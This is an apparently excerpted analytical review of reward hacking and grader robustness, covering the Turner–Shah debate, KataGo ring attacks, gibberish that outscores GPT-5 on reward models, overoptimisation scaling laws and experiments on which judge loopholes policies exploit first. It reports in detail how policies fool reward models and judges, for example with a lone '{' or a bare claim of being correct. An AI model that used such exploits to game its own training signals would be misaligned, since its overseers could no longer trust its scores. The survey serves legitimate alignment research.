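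Turner argued that an agent's values can be imperfect because they direct its search, and the agent does not search for inputs that activate them as strongly as possible. A grader for an agent that wants high grades cannot be imperfect in the same way, because one bad error anywhere can determine which plan the agent chooses.

He also expected a sufficiently reflective agent to protect its values from being fooled. Suppose an agent that values diamonds is deciding what to think about next. It could work on better methods of making diamonds, or it could simulate a superintelligence that would trick it into approving a useless plan. The agent might rate the useless plan extremely highly after thinking it through, but it can predict beforehand that running the simulation would lead to few diamonds, so it works on the methods. Vivek Hebbar, a commenter, gave a similar account in which an agent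 uses its own evaluator to rate the plan "search very widely and do whatever I rate highest". An evaluator that takes its own weaknesses into account gives that plan a low rating.

Turner wrote rough pseudocode for such an agent. The agent begins with an empty plan, generates five possible changes and adopts one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats these steps and then carries out the plan, which may itself be to search in a different way. He suggested creating the agent by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, and acknowledged that this proposal leaves questions open.

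Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. A correspondent imagined him reading popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the child would be overrating the plan. He claimed only that value-child does not look for such errors on purpose, whereas evaluation-child does.

### The conflict between programmer and agent

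Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner's design looks free of conflict only because its description leaves out the programmer. The agent values diamonds as it understands them, and its concept may differ from the programmer's. If the agent finds something that fits only its own concept, the programmer would consider this exploiting a loophole, even if the agent considers it a clever discovery. In a design with a grader, the loophole comes from a difference between the programmer's concept and the grader's.

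Byrnes added that Turner's objections apply only to simple, static graders that face an enormous range of plans and cannot consider, for example, whether a plan seems sketchy. A grader could compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and average the patterns' grades. It would work about as well without a few of the patterns, much as a person would still like candy without a few of the rules behind that preference. Graders can also change as they learn.

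Turner attributed much of this disagreement to unclear writing, and he wrote his December 2022 clarification partly in response to Byrnes. Under the clarification, an agent may consult a grader as long as the grade is not its main or only goal. This settles the point about graders as components, but not the point about the programmer.

Turner answered a similar objection elsewhere by comparing an adult who likes lattes with a child who likes mochas. The child is not searching for drinks that the adult would mistakenly approve of. The comparison describes the child's motives fairly and explains why small differences in values might be harmless. Turner accepted that large differences are not, since an AI that valued paperclips would make plans that are systematically bad for people. The outcome then depends on how close the agent's values are to the intended ones, so the problem of teaching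 a concept by example remains.

This was the main point of Shah's reply. Suppose that during training an agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the developers reward it because they believe the diamonds are real. They may be training it to value pictures of diamonds. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may eventually fill the universe with clear quartz. The agent doesn't try to fool anyone in either case. To give it the right values, the developers had to evaluate its behaviour correctly during training, and they would need the same ability to build a robust grader.

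Charles Foster, who defended the design based on values, replied that the grade-seeking design requires more of developers. They have to make the agent want high grades and also build a grader that it cannot exploit. Developers of an agent that values diamonds only have to give it that value, after which it can use its own intelligence to avoid mistakes. Turner likewise argued that training requires correct rewards only in situations that actually occur, until the agent is intelligent enough to guide its own training. A grader for a grade-seeking agent has to be right about every plan the agent could consider.

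Shah accepted that the grade-seeking design has an extra requirement, but he thought both requirements came from the same problem, the difficulty of judging what a capable model is doing, and that solving it would make either design workable. By the end, he and Foster nearly agreed that neither design is obviously better. Foster still preferred an agent with the right values, because an agent that wants high grades has to be restrained for as long as it runs. Shah leaned towards the grade-seeking agent for cases where people do not yet know what they want an AI to value.

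Foster argues persuasively that developers have to be right in fewer situations. This does not show that those situations are easy to handle. An error in a few of the rewards an agent actually receives can give it a lasting mistaken value, which Turner's diamond agent would then protect from change.

### Does every capable planner search for its own errors?

Shah also questioned whether the pseudocode differed from the design it was meant to replace. The pseudocode repeatedly changes a plan to increase an evaluation's output, which looked to him like an ordinary search for high grades. Turner answered that improving a plan step by step is very different from finding the highest-rated plan. He also argued that the two agents would think of different plans to begin with, because an agent rewarded in training for diamonds has learned to think of ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for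 high grades has learned to think of ways to study the grader.

These differences are plausible, but they are matters of degree and history, and Turner admitted that he had no exact definition of an agent that optimises for grades. It is therefore unclear which designs the verdict "doomed" covers, which weakens it. Shah objected in particular to applying it to proposals such as *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge.

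Considering fewer plans reduces the optimiser's curse, and Turner pointed out that people usually compare only a few. Shah replied that a small number is no protection by itself, because the process that selected those few plans could also favour errors.

He gave an example with no separate grader. An AI that values diamonds runs a vast number of factories and finds a process that uses 0.001% less energy but leaves impurities in the stones. At that scale the saving is enormous, so the AI has a strong reason to test how impure a stone can be and still fit its own concept of a diamond. Turner answered that this agent wants to avoid errors about diamonds, while an agent that wants high grades welcomes them. That distinction holds if the agent can recognise an error, but where the concept is vague, it may have nothing to check its answer against.

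Dai argued that people throughout history have regularly talked themselves into destructive ideologies and cults without setting out to fool their own values. An AI that matched the achievements of a whole society, Dai suggested, might have to explore as many ideas as a society does, with as many chances to find a dangerous one. Turner noted that in most such cases other people spread the ideas and optimise them to persuade. Dai replied that many of the ideas came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and Turner said that this had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

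Another commenter argued that values made of situational habits are only a stage. In the commenter's example, value-child moves to a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes and his lessons are recorded videos that he can always put off. His old habits no longer fit, so to keep working he has to recognise that they all served the goal of working hard, adopt that goal explicitly and plan for it. The commenter expected a capable AI to do this with all its values and end up maximising a single goal, which may look quite unlike the habits it came from.

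Turner answered this kind of worry by arguing that an agent that already values diamonds will not choose to become "smarter" in a way that leads it to deceive itself, because it can foresee that it would then make fewer diamonds. This works if the agent can predict the effects of changing its own mind and has the right values when it gains that ability, but the design guarantees neither condition. Shah observed that the same defence is available to an agent with a good grader, because the grader can give low marks to plans that would lead to the grader being fooled later.

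Dai also objected that if thorough search gives better results, an AI that limits its search will lose to a competitor that does not. Turner thought the AI that limits its search would have the advantage, because one that searches everything wastes effort defending its evaluation against plans it need not have considered. Which of them is right depends on how often the best plans are among those a cautious agent avoids considering, and neither offered a way to measure this.

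### Whether trained models pursue the grade

Good behaviour during training cannot show which of the two children a model resembles, since both behave well at first. Foster illustrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs to a coin. If the coin is always at the far right during training, an agent that wants the coin behaves exactly like one that wants to reach the right-hand corner, but the two can be told apart by moving the coin.

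The experiments with flawed graders in 2025 and 2026 similarly separated good work from high scores, and the models often did what scored well. But a model can do this because it aims for a high score or because training has reinforced a habit that happened to earn one. When Zhao and colleagues' policy began answering questions with little more than the word "Solution", a reinforced habit was enough to explain it, and nothing in the policy's output suggested a plan to deceive the judge.

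Wang and colleagues' results with planted biases also fit this explanation. Their policy took dozens or hundreds of training steps to learn a rewarded feature, and in two runs it never did. A model that knew about a bonus for blessings and wanted it could have written a blessing immediately. This is only weak evidence against a desire for high scores, because a model that had not discovered the bonus could not have pursued it. The results do show that a grader's error can take over a model's behaviour without the kind of agent Turner and Baker describe.

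The puzzle experiments of Helff and colleagues are harder to interpret. Only the models trained with verifiable rewards listed labels instead of finding a general rule. These models may have reasoned about their checker and inferred that only the labels mattered, or they may equally have learned from many earlier tasks that listing cases is rewarded. The two groups of models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that this training alone caused the behaviour, still less that the models wanted high scores.

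A more direct test would be to tell the model that the user wants a general rule but the grader now rewards something else, such as very short answers. A model with a fixed habit of listing labels would keep listing them, a model that aimed to help the user would state a rule, and a model that aimed for a high score would give a very short answer.

The experimenters would need to run the same test before training, because models readily follow grading criteria they are shown. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model did so when its prompt included the rubric. Only an increase in this behavior after training, in cases where the criteria conflict with the user's request, would be good evidence that training had made the model pursue the grade.

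## Whether more capable models learn more robust concepts

Developers will replace today's graders with larger and better-trained ones. If the new models learn concepts closer to people's, policies may find them hard to fool even without special repairs. But if they improve mainly on typical cases, counterexamples will remain, and more capable policies will be searching for them.

### Two reasons for optimism

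Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, also proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it. A one-litre container of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, but someone outside it can predict nearly everything they need from the air's temperature, pressure and volume. According to the hypothesis, everyday concepts such as "tree" are also compact summaries of what matters at a distance, and many kinds of learning system should arrive at roughly the same summaries because the summaries depend mostly on the world rather than on the learner.

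If the hypothesis is right, a network that predicts the world well should already contain something close to the human concept of a clean office. Labels would then only have to identify this concept, which takes far fewer examples than teaching it from scratch.

However, a network can contain a concept without using it to calculate a reward. Separately trained image classifiers also relied on many of the same patterns, including ones that people don't notice, so networks can agree with one another without agreeing with people. It is less obvious that the world determines a single concept of "helpful" than that it determines a single concept of "tree".

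Another argument for optimism is that, even if the reward model's concepts aren't robust, developers can keep collecting labels on the policy's latest outputs and refitting the reward model. Any exploit the policy has found will appear among these outputs, and people will mark it down. The reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, so a less robust model just needs more labels. Larger models tend to learn a task from fewer examples, so the number of labels needed should fall as models grow.

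The number of labels needed to correct a reward model depends on how widely each correction generalises. Suppose the model has 1,000 weaknesses that a policy could reach, and each round of corrections takes 200 labels. If each round removes half of the remaining weaknesses, ten rounds and 2,000 labels leave about one. If each round removes only the weakness that the policy has just exploited, removing them all takes 1,000 rounds and 200,000 labels. If developers needed that many labels, they might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

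The argument also assumes that people recognise exploits and label them soon enough. This is easier when training draws out an ability the starting model already has, which may take few steps. Teaching a model to do something better than any person can would probably take much more training, with more opportunities for exploits between rounds of labelling. People would also find the outputs harder to judge.

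### Incentive and ability to exploit a grader

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argued the opposite in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It expected worst-case performance to keep lagging behind average performance, so it favoured alignment methods that still work when a person or a training process can fool the models those methods rely on.

The essay calls the model that developers want to align the *main system*, and a model that helps to train or check it a *helper*. A reward model is one kind of helper. The danger depends on whether the main system has the incentive and the ability to exploit the helper. The incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the main system's training signal. The ability depends on how much computing power the main system can use to search for exploits and how much information it has about the helper.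 That information might be limited to the general type of test, or the main system might be able to query the helper or have access to its weights.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
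| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification, in which copies of an imitating model answer parts of a question | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that check a model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The essay acknowledges that these ratings are subjective but gives reasons for them. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of human examples doesn't reward it for fooling anyone, but it limits the model's performance to about human level. Imitative amplification gives a model an incentive to avoid sending its copies confusing questions. But the model is also well placed to find its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could corrupt the answers that build on it.

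An auditing tool can gradually select for models that pass it, although it seems safer because the main system earns no reward for passing. Developers are unlikely to throw away an expensive model after one failed check, and will probably adjust the training and try again. If a check wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time, and developers make 20 attempts that all produce bad models, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the results are independent.

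FAR.AI's essay suggests keeping helpers separate from the main system where possible and using several very different checks, so that one exploit is unlikely to defeat them all. Developers could also start from imitation and add only a limited amount of reinforcement learning. Another proposal is to periodically reset the policy to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest reward model. This could work even if the reward model fails against new exploits, as long as it doesn't keep failing against the same one.

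The essay also gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before *transformative AI* arrives, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. "Solved" means that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Smaller failures are acceptable, such as a system that an attacker can always trick into giving up 10% more in a trade.

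The first figure was low partly because progress on images had been slow. In 2022, a leading method for making classifiers provably resistant to small changes in an image classified 84% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, an accuracy that standard classifiers had reached four years earlier. The essay calls this loss of performance on ordinary inputs a *robustness tax*.

The 45% reflects the money and automated research that might go into the problem once much of the economy depends on AI. Cryptography is a hopeful precedent. Codebreakers broke one cipher after another for centuries, and the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but the standard adopted in 2001 has withstood intense scrutiny. The 35% reflects the possibility that attackers will keep improving as fast as defenders. General intelligence also may not be enough for robustness, since cults can manipulate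 even generally intelligent humans.

Combined, the estimates give an 80% chance that robustness will still be unsolved when transformative AI arrives. This doesn't refute the argument from labelling, because a reward model that a determined attacker could easily fool might still be right about nearly everything its current policy writes. The estimates also cover AI systems other than graders, including deployed systems that hostile states attack.

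### KataGo's blind spot

The essay's best evidence that ability doesn't guarantee robustness comes from Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. With about 2,000 search steps, or *visits*, per move, it plays far better than any person. FAR.AI chose Go because the two players want opposite results, so the main purpose of training is to resist an opponent's tricks.

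A team that included FAR.AI researchers trained an attacker to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and still won 76% when KataGo searched 10 million visits per move.

The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time, although the trick is easy to explain to a novice. In effect, KataGo had learned a concept of a safe group from millions of games, and it works almost everywhere except on rings.

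*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to the program's practice games. In the second, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new program built with a *vision transformer*, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

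| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attacks, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, found by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small interior, found by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
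| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones, and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. The separate attacker against the nine-round defence took less than 5%, and the last attacker took 26%.

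The defences did have some effect. The original attacker never won against the version trained on its positions, and in the nine-round training KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute. Extra search can also defeat some new attacks, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. But a new attacker could always find a variation that worked, often one that a person could hardly tell apart from the previous one.

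The nine-round training is the closest match to the argument from labelling, because it repeatedly corrects the errors that an opponent has just found. The result is discouraging, because corrections for one kind of ring generalised poorly to other rings. An optimist could reply that nine rounds are very few. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a search that needed less computing power could supply many more corrections.

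KataGo is weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis because it was trained only on Go, mostly by playing opponents of its own strength that choose moves the same way. Tseng and colleagues suspect that such games do little to make it explore the positions in which its concept fails. A language model learns from a far wider range of situations, so its concepts might generalise more like people's. Still, KataGo shows that a system can greatly exceed human ability in a subject without learning a simple concept that any amateur can learn.

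### How robustness changes with size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models as classifiers, for example to recognise spam or positive film reviews. Two of the tasks used people's preferences between more and less helpful or harmless replies, which reward models also learn from. The attacks searched for a short string of characters that, when added to the text, would change the model's answer but not the correct answer.

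Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one in the same family with 124 million. In a second family, larger models were somewhat more robust at judging harmlessness but not clearly so at judging helpfulness. Even without an attack, the largest models got only about 61% to 71% of examples right on these two tasks.

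Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the attacks. In each round, they searched for 200 new attacked examples using the current model and added them to a pool from which they drew training data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, as expected from the argument from labelling. However, they needed more computing power because each step requires more computation in a larger model.

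The larger models often generalised better too. After training against strings at the end of the text, the large spam classifiers kept most of their resistance when the string appeared slightly earlier, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model at any size tested reliably resisted a string at the beginning, though the change in position would make no difference to a human reader.

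Correcting a reward model would take more work than these experiments suggest. The added strings left the correct answer unchanged, so the program could label each attacked example automatically. But when a policy writes a new answer about medication, someone has to judge it. Halving the number of examples doesn't reduce the total work if each one takes an expert four times as long to judge.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. If a defender spends D on training against attacks, the attacker's cost A of keeping a fixed success rate grows roughly as

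A ∝ D^s.

When s equals 1, the success rate stays the same if both sides double their compute. In the spam experiments, s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled. If s were 0.5, the attacker would need only 10 times as much compute to offset a 100-fold increase by the defender. The formula describes how compute requirements grow, so a defender with a low s could still start with a large advantage.

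The advantage to the attacker shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, attacking sufficiently large models would eventually take more computing power than defending them. This supports the optimists, but it requires extending the trend beyond 12 billion parameters. The benefit of scale also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the computing power needed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests about 20-fold for one type of attack, but only 2.8-fold for a less compute-intensive one. However, a model 14 times as large also takes about 14 times as much computing power to run.

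Better graders make fewer mistakes on some tests, as the newer judges and the strong rubric judge did. But a lower error rate on fixed answers, or against a policy of fixed ability, doesn't show what happens when policies also improve.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested how far a reward model's worst-case performance can diverge from its average performance. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They asked whether a search could find text that people would immediately recognise as meaningless but the model would score above a good answer.

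Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model on a reward model's scores alone, without access to the reward model's internals. Before the reward model scored the language model's responses, a fixed substitution turned them into gibberish by swapping their *tokens*, the word fragments that such models read and write, for others. The researchers tried two substitutions. One read the tokens' code numbers using another model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled the vocabulary at random.

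They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. An attack succeeded if its response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They repeated the experiment on a second reward model based on Qwen3-8B.

| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Attacks that succeeded | Mean score, Qwen-based model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
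| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish found using another vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish found using a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The reward models gave random tokens low scores, so they don't reward gibberish in general. Before training, the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and only about 1% succeeded. As with the image classifiers that withstood random noise, the failures appeared only through a search for them.

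One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced a jumble of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. This response scored 43.75, and GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 13.12 means a person would prefer GPT-5's story about once in 500,000 comparisons.

The error also depended on the length of the response. In the attack that used another vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of the responses scored about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. A test that used shorter responses would have missed most of the error.

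This is strong evidence for one part of FAR.AI's view. The reward model that scored best on a standard test of ordinary answers was badly wrong about text that no person would find difficult to judge. The result doesn't show that the gap between average and worst-case performance grows with model size, because both targets had 8 billion parameters. Adv-RM fooled a reward model with 340 billion parameters using readable text, so larger models can also be fooled, but the two experiments differ too much to show a trend.

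The search also had no KL penalty, which would normally penalize such text heavily. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a 2,048-token response a probability of one in 10,000, while the trained policy writes that response almost every time. The logarithm in the penalty is then about 2,048 × 9.2, or 18,900. Even with a small β of 0.01, the penalty is about 189 points, far more than the 26 points by which the best gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers. An ordinary policy would also be unlikely to discover this gibberish, because it writes readable text with no substitution to scramble it.

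Supporters of the argument from labelling can add that people would reject such responses at once. The important question is how many responses people would have to reject before the reward model stopped rewarding gibberish in general. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on their examples but didn't test this. The two substitutions produced different kinds of gibberish, so one useful test would be to train a reward model on examples from one and attack it using the other.

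### A measurement that could decide

FAR.AI's essay proposed comparing how quickly robustness and ordinary capability improve as models grow. The gap between them widens if robustness improves more slowly, but larger models may eventually close it if robustness improves faster.

As graders get larger, their error rate on ordinary comparisons and the success rate of attacks on them can both fall while the ratio of attack success to ordinary error rises. A developer who checked only that both rates were falling would miss this. Suppose that each tenfold increase in size halves a grader's ordinary error rate, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, while the share of prompts on which an attack succeeds falls from 80% to 60% and then 45%. The attack's success rate rises from 8 times the ordinary error rate to 12 times and then 18 times.

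For reward functions, the attacker should be a policy whose ability increases with the grader's. Researchers could train graders of several sizes on the same initial labels and pair each with a policy of similar ability. They would train each policy against its grader, have people label samples of the policy's new outputs, and refit the grader whenever the grader's score rose while the reference score fell. Restoring the policy to its last good version after each failure would keep earlier exploits from affecting later results.

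The experiment would mainly measure how many new human labels are needed for a fixed improvement in the reference score. Ideally, the tasks would have correct answers that the experimenters know but the grader and labellers can't see, such as the locations of faults deliberately placed in long programs. The experimenters could then tell when a policy had fooled the labellers as well as the grader, a problem that more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix. They should also record the hours spent on each label, since fewer but much harder judgements could take more time in total.

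Howe and colleagues measured part of this and found that the number of corrections fell as models grew. But they used artificial attacks and automatic labels, and the attackers didn't become more capable along with the models. If the cost of labelling still falls when policies search for counterexamples and people judge them, poor robustness is a manageable expense, as the optimists claim. If the cost rises with each generation, or policies increasingly fool the labellers too, developers will need methods that work even when graders can be fooled.

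## Whether ordinary training finds the counterexamples, and whether limiting it helps

A counterexample does harm only if training reaches it. Most of the strongest attacks on graders came from searches designed to fool them. Ordinary training only optimizes for a higher score, and it starts from a model that mostly writes sensible answers. Developers can also limit how far training changes that model.

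Ordinary training can find some of a grader's mistakes. In an early case, from the project behind *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp a ball from people's choices between video clips, but it learned only to appear to grasp it. In a short clip, a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand holding one, so people rewarded what looked like a grasp when they meant to reward a real one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) recall the case in a footnote to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

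The same project found that collecting feedback throughout training, rather than only at the start, prevented agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This works when people can see the weakness in the new clips, but having them choose between more clips from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the hand's misleading behavior.

### The rise and fall of the reference score

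Researchers need a reference score at every stage of training to see how the damage grows, but human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each small reward model and tracked the scores that the large model gave the policy's responses.

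They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n responses and the small reward model picks its favourite. The alternative was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the reference score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d)

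The starting policy scores 0. Roughly, α describes how much of the early improvement is real, and β describes how quickly errors overtake it. Both can depend on the reward model.

In reinforcement learning with illustrative values of 0.6 for α and 0.2 for β, a KL divergence of 25 gives a d of 5 and a reference score of 5 × (0.6 − 0.2 × 1.61) = 1.39. The reference score peaks at 1.48 when the divergence reaches about 55, then falls to 0.88 at 225 and returns to zero at about 403, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. Under this formula, the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, whatever the values of α and β. A developer who stops somewhat late therefore loses only part of the improvement.

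Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and its predictions then held for up to 60,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000 candidates, it picked a remark about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The large model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. With 30,000 candidates, the small model picked an answer about a pothole, which the large model scored even higher than the sponge. Results for single prompts are noisy, and only the average over many prompts follows the curve. The large model's score for the pothole answer also shows that it is an imperfect substitute for people. An experiment like this cannot detect mistakes in the raters' own judgement, such as the one that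 rewarded the robot hand.

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger reward models had a lower β, so the reference score fell more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but it peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects more capable policies to exploit a grader faster, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating to models that could deliberately manipulate a grader.

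Some methods train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference score. It is less clear how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for that.

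### Retraining the grader between rounds

Developers can also stop early, collect labels on the policy's new outputs, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, its final reference score rises by

β · d · ln k.

In the illustration, a policy at a distance of 15 scores 0.88 after one long run and 5.03 after four short ones. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

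Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. In the first round, the reference score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. However, the improvements levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in the fourth with every design they tried.

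The best design trained each reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average reference score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the trained policy's weights with those it had started from worked better than continuing, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

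These results support FAR.AI's proposal to reset the policy periodically, although each reset discards what the policy has learned. They also show that new labels on a policy's outputs may not be enough to undo a habit that earlier training has reinforced. The models were very small, and new outputs might be harder for people to judge but aren't for a simulated rater, so the experiment provides little evidence about the cost of doing this with human labels.

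### Which mistake a policy finds first

The curves describe the total effect of a grader's mistakes without identifying any of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* asked whether developers can predict, before training, which mistake a policy will exploit first. Its answer uses a quantity called *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

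A pattern's exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards it receives per step at the start of training. For example, suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 2% of them contain one pattern and the judge accepts 61% of those, the pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step. If 1% contain another pattern and the judge accepts 90% of those, its exposure is 2.3. The policy should exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the rarer one.

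These percentages come from a real run, in which the two patterns made up 2% and 1% of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the policy produced them 2.1% and 0.6% of the time, so the measured exposures were 3.3 and 1.4. The more common pattern, a claim that an advanced algorithm had found the answer to be correct, was the first to increase sharply, at step 60.

In the main experiment, the researchers planted 14 patterns in the same way. They took 2,000 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's own correct answers to mathematics problems, replaced about a quarter of them with strings such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be right, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. They measured how often each version produced each pattern and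 how often each of seven judges accepted it. They then trained the policies for 300 steps with a judge as the only reward and no KL penalty.

A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in these runs, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began.

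All 12 cases came from hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the runs on easier problems led to exploitation. The likely reason lies in the training algorithm, which compares eight responses to the same problem and gives a reward more weight when few of the eight receive one. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses, the weight of each reward is

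√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The weight is 1.9 at 20% acceptance, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.7 at 64%, which is typical of the easier ones. A trick that earns a reward therefore changes the policy much more on problems where honest attempts usually fail. This is awkward for developers, who most want training to help with tasks that a model cannot yet do.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. A small DeepSeek model scored 93.3% on the policy's ordinary answers, and a version fine-tuned to check answers scored 97.9%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

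The researchers also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. Developers who repair graders by searching for the highest-scoring mistakes, without considering how often the policy makes each one, can end up fixing mistakes that training wouldn't have reached. Even when they fix one that the policy does exploit, the repair may delay further exploitation only briefly.

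Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, after the first exploit had spread, another that the judge accepted more often spread too. By then most responses were earning rewards, so only an exploit with a higher acceptance rate could still become more common.

The most important limitation is that the patterns were planted. Of 174,760 responses from the original policy, only 19 showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which of several available mistakes a small policy exploits first, and its controls suggest that initially rare mistakes can go unexploited for a whole run.

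Longer training might still find them. The first patterns to spread rapidly had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand. At 0.03 rewards per step, reaching 234 would take 7,800 steps if the rate never rose. Policies also find such patterns when nobody has planted them. Zhao and colleagues discovered that their judge scored near-empty answers too highly only after a policy had begun to write them.

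### What limits can do

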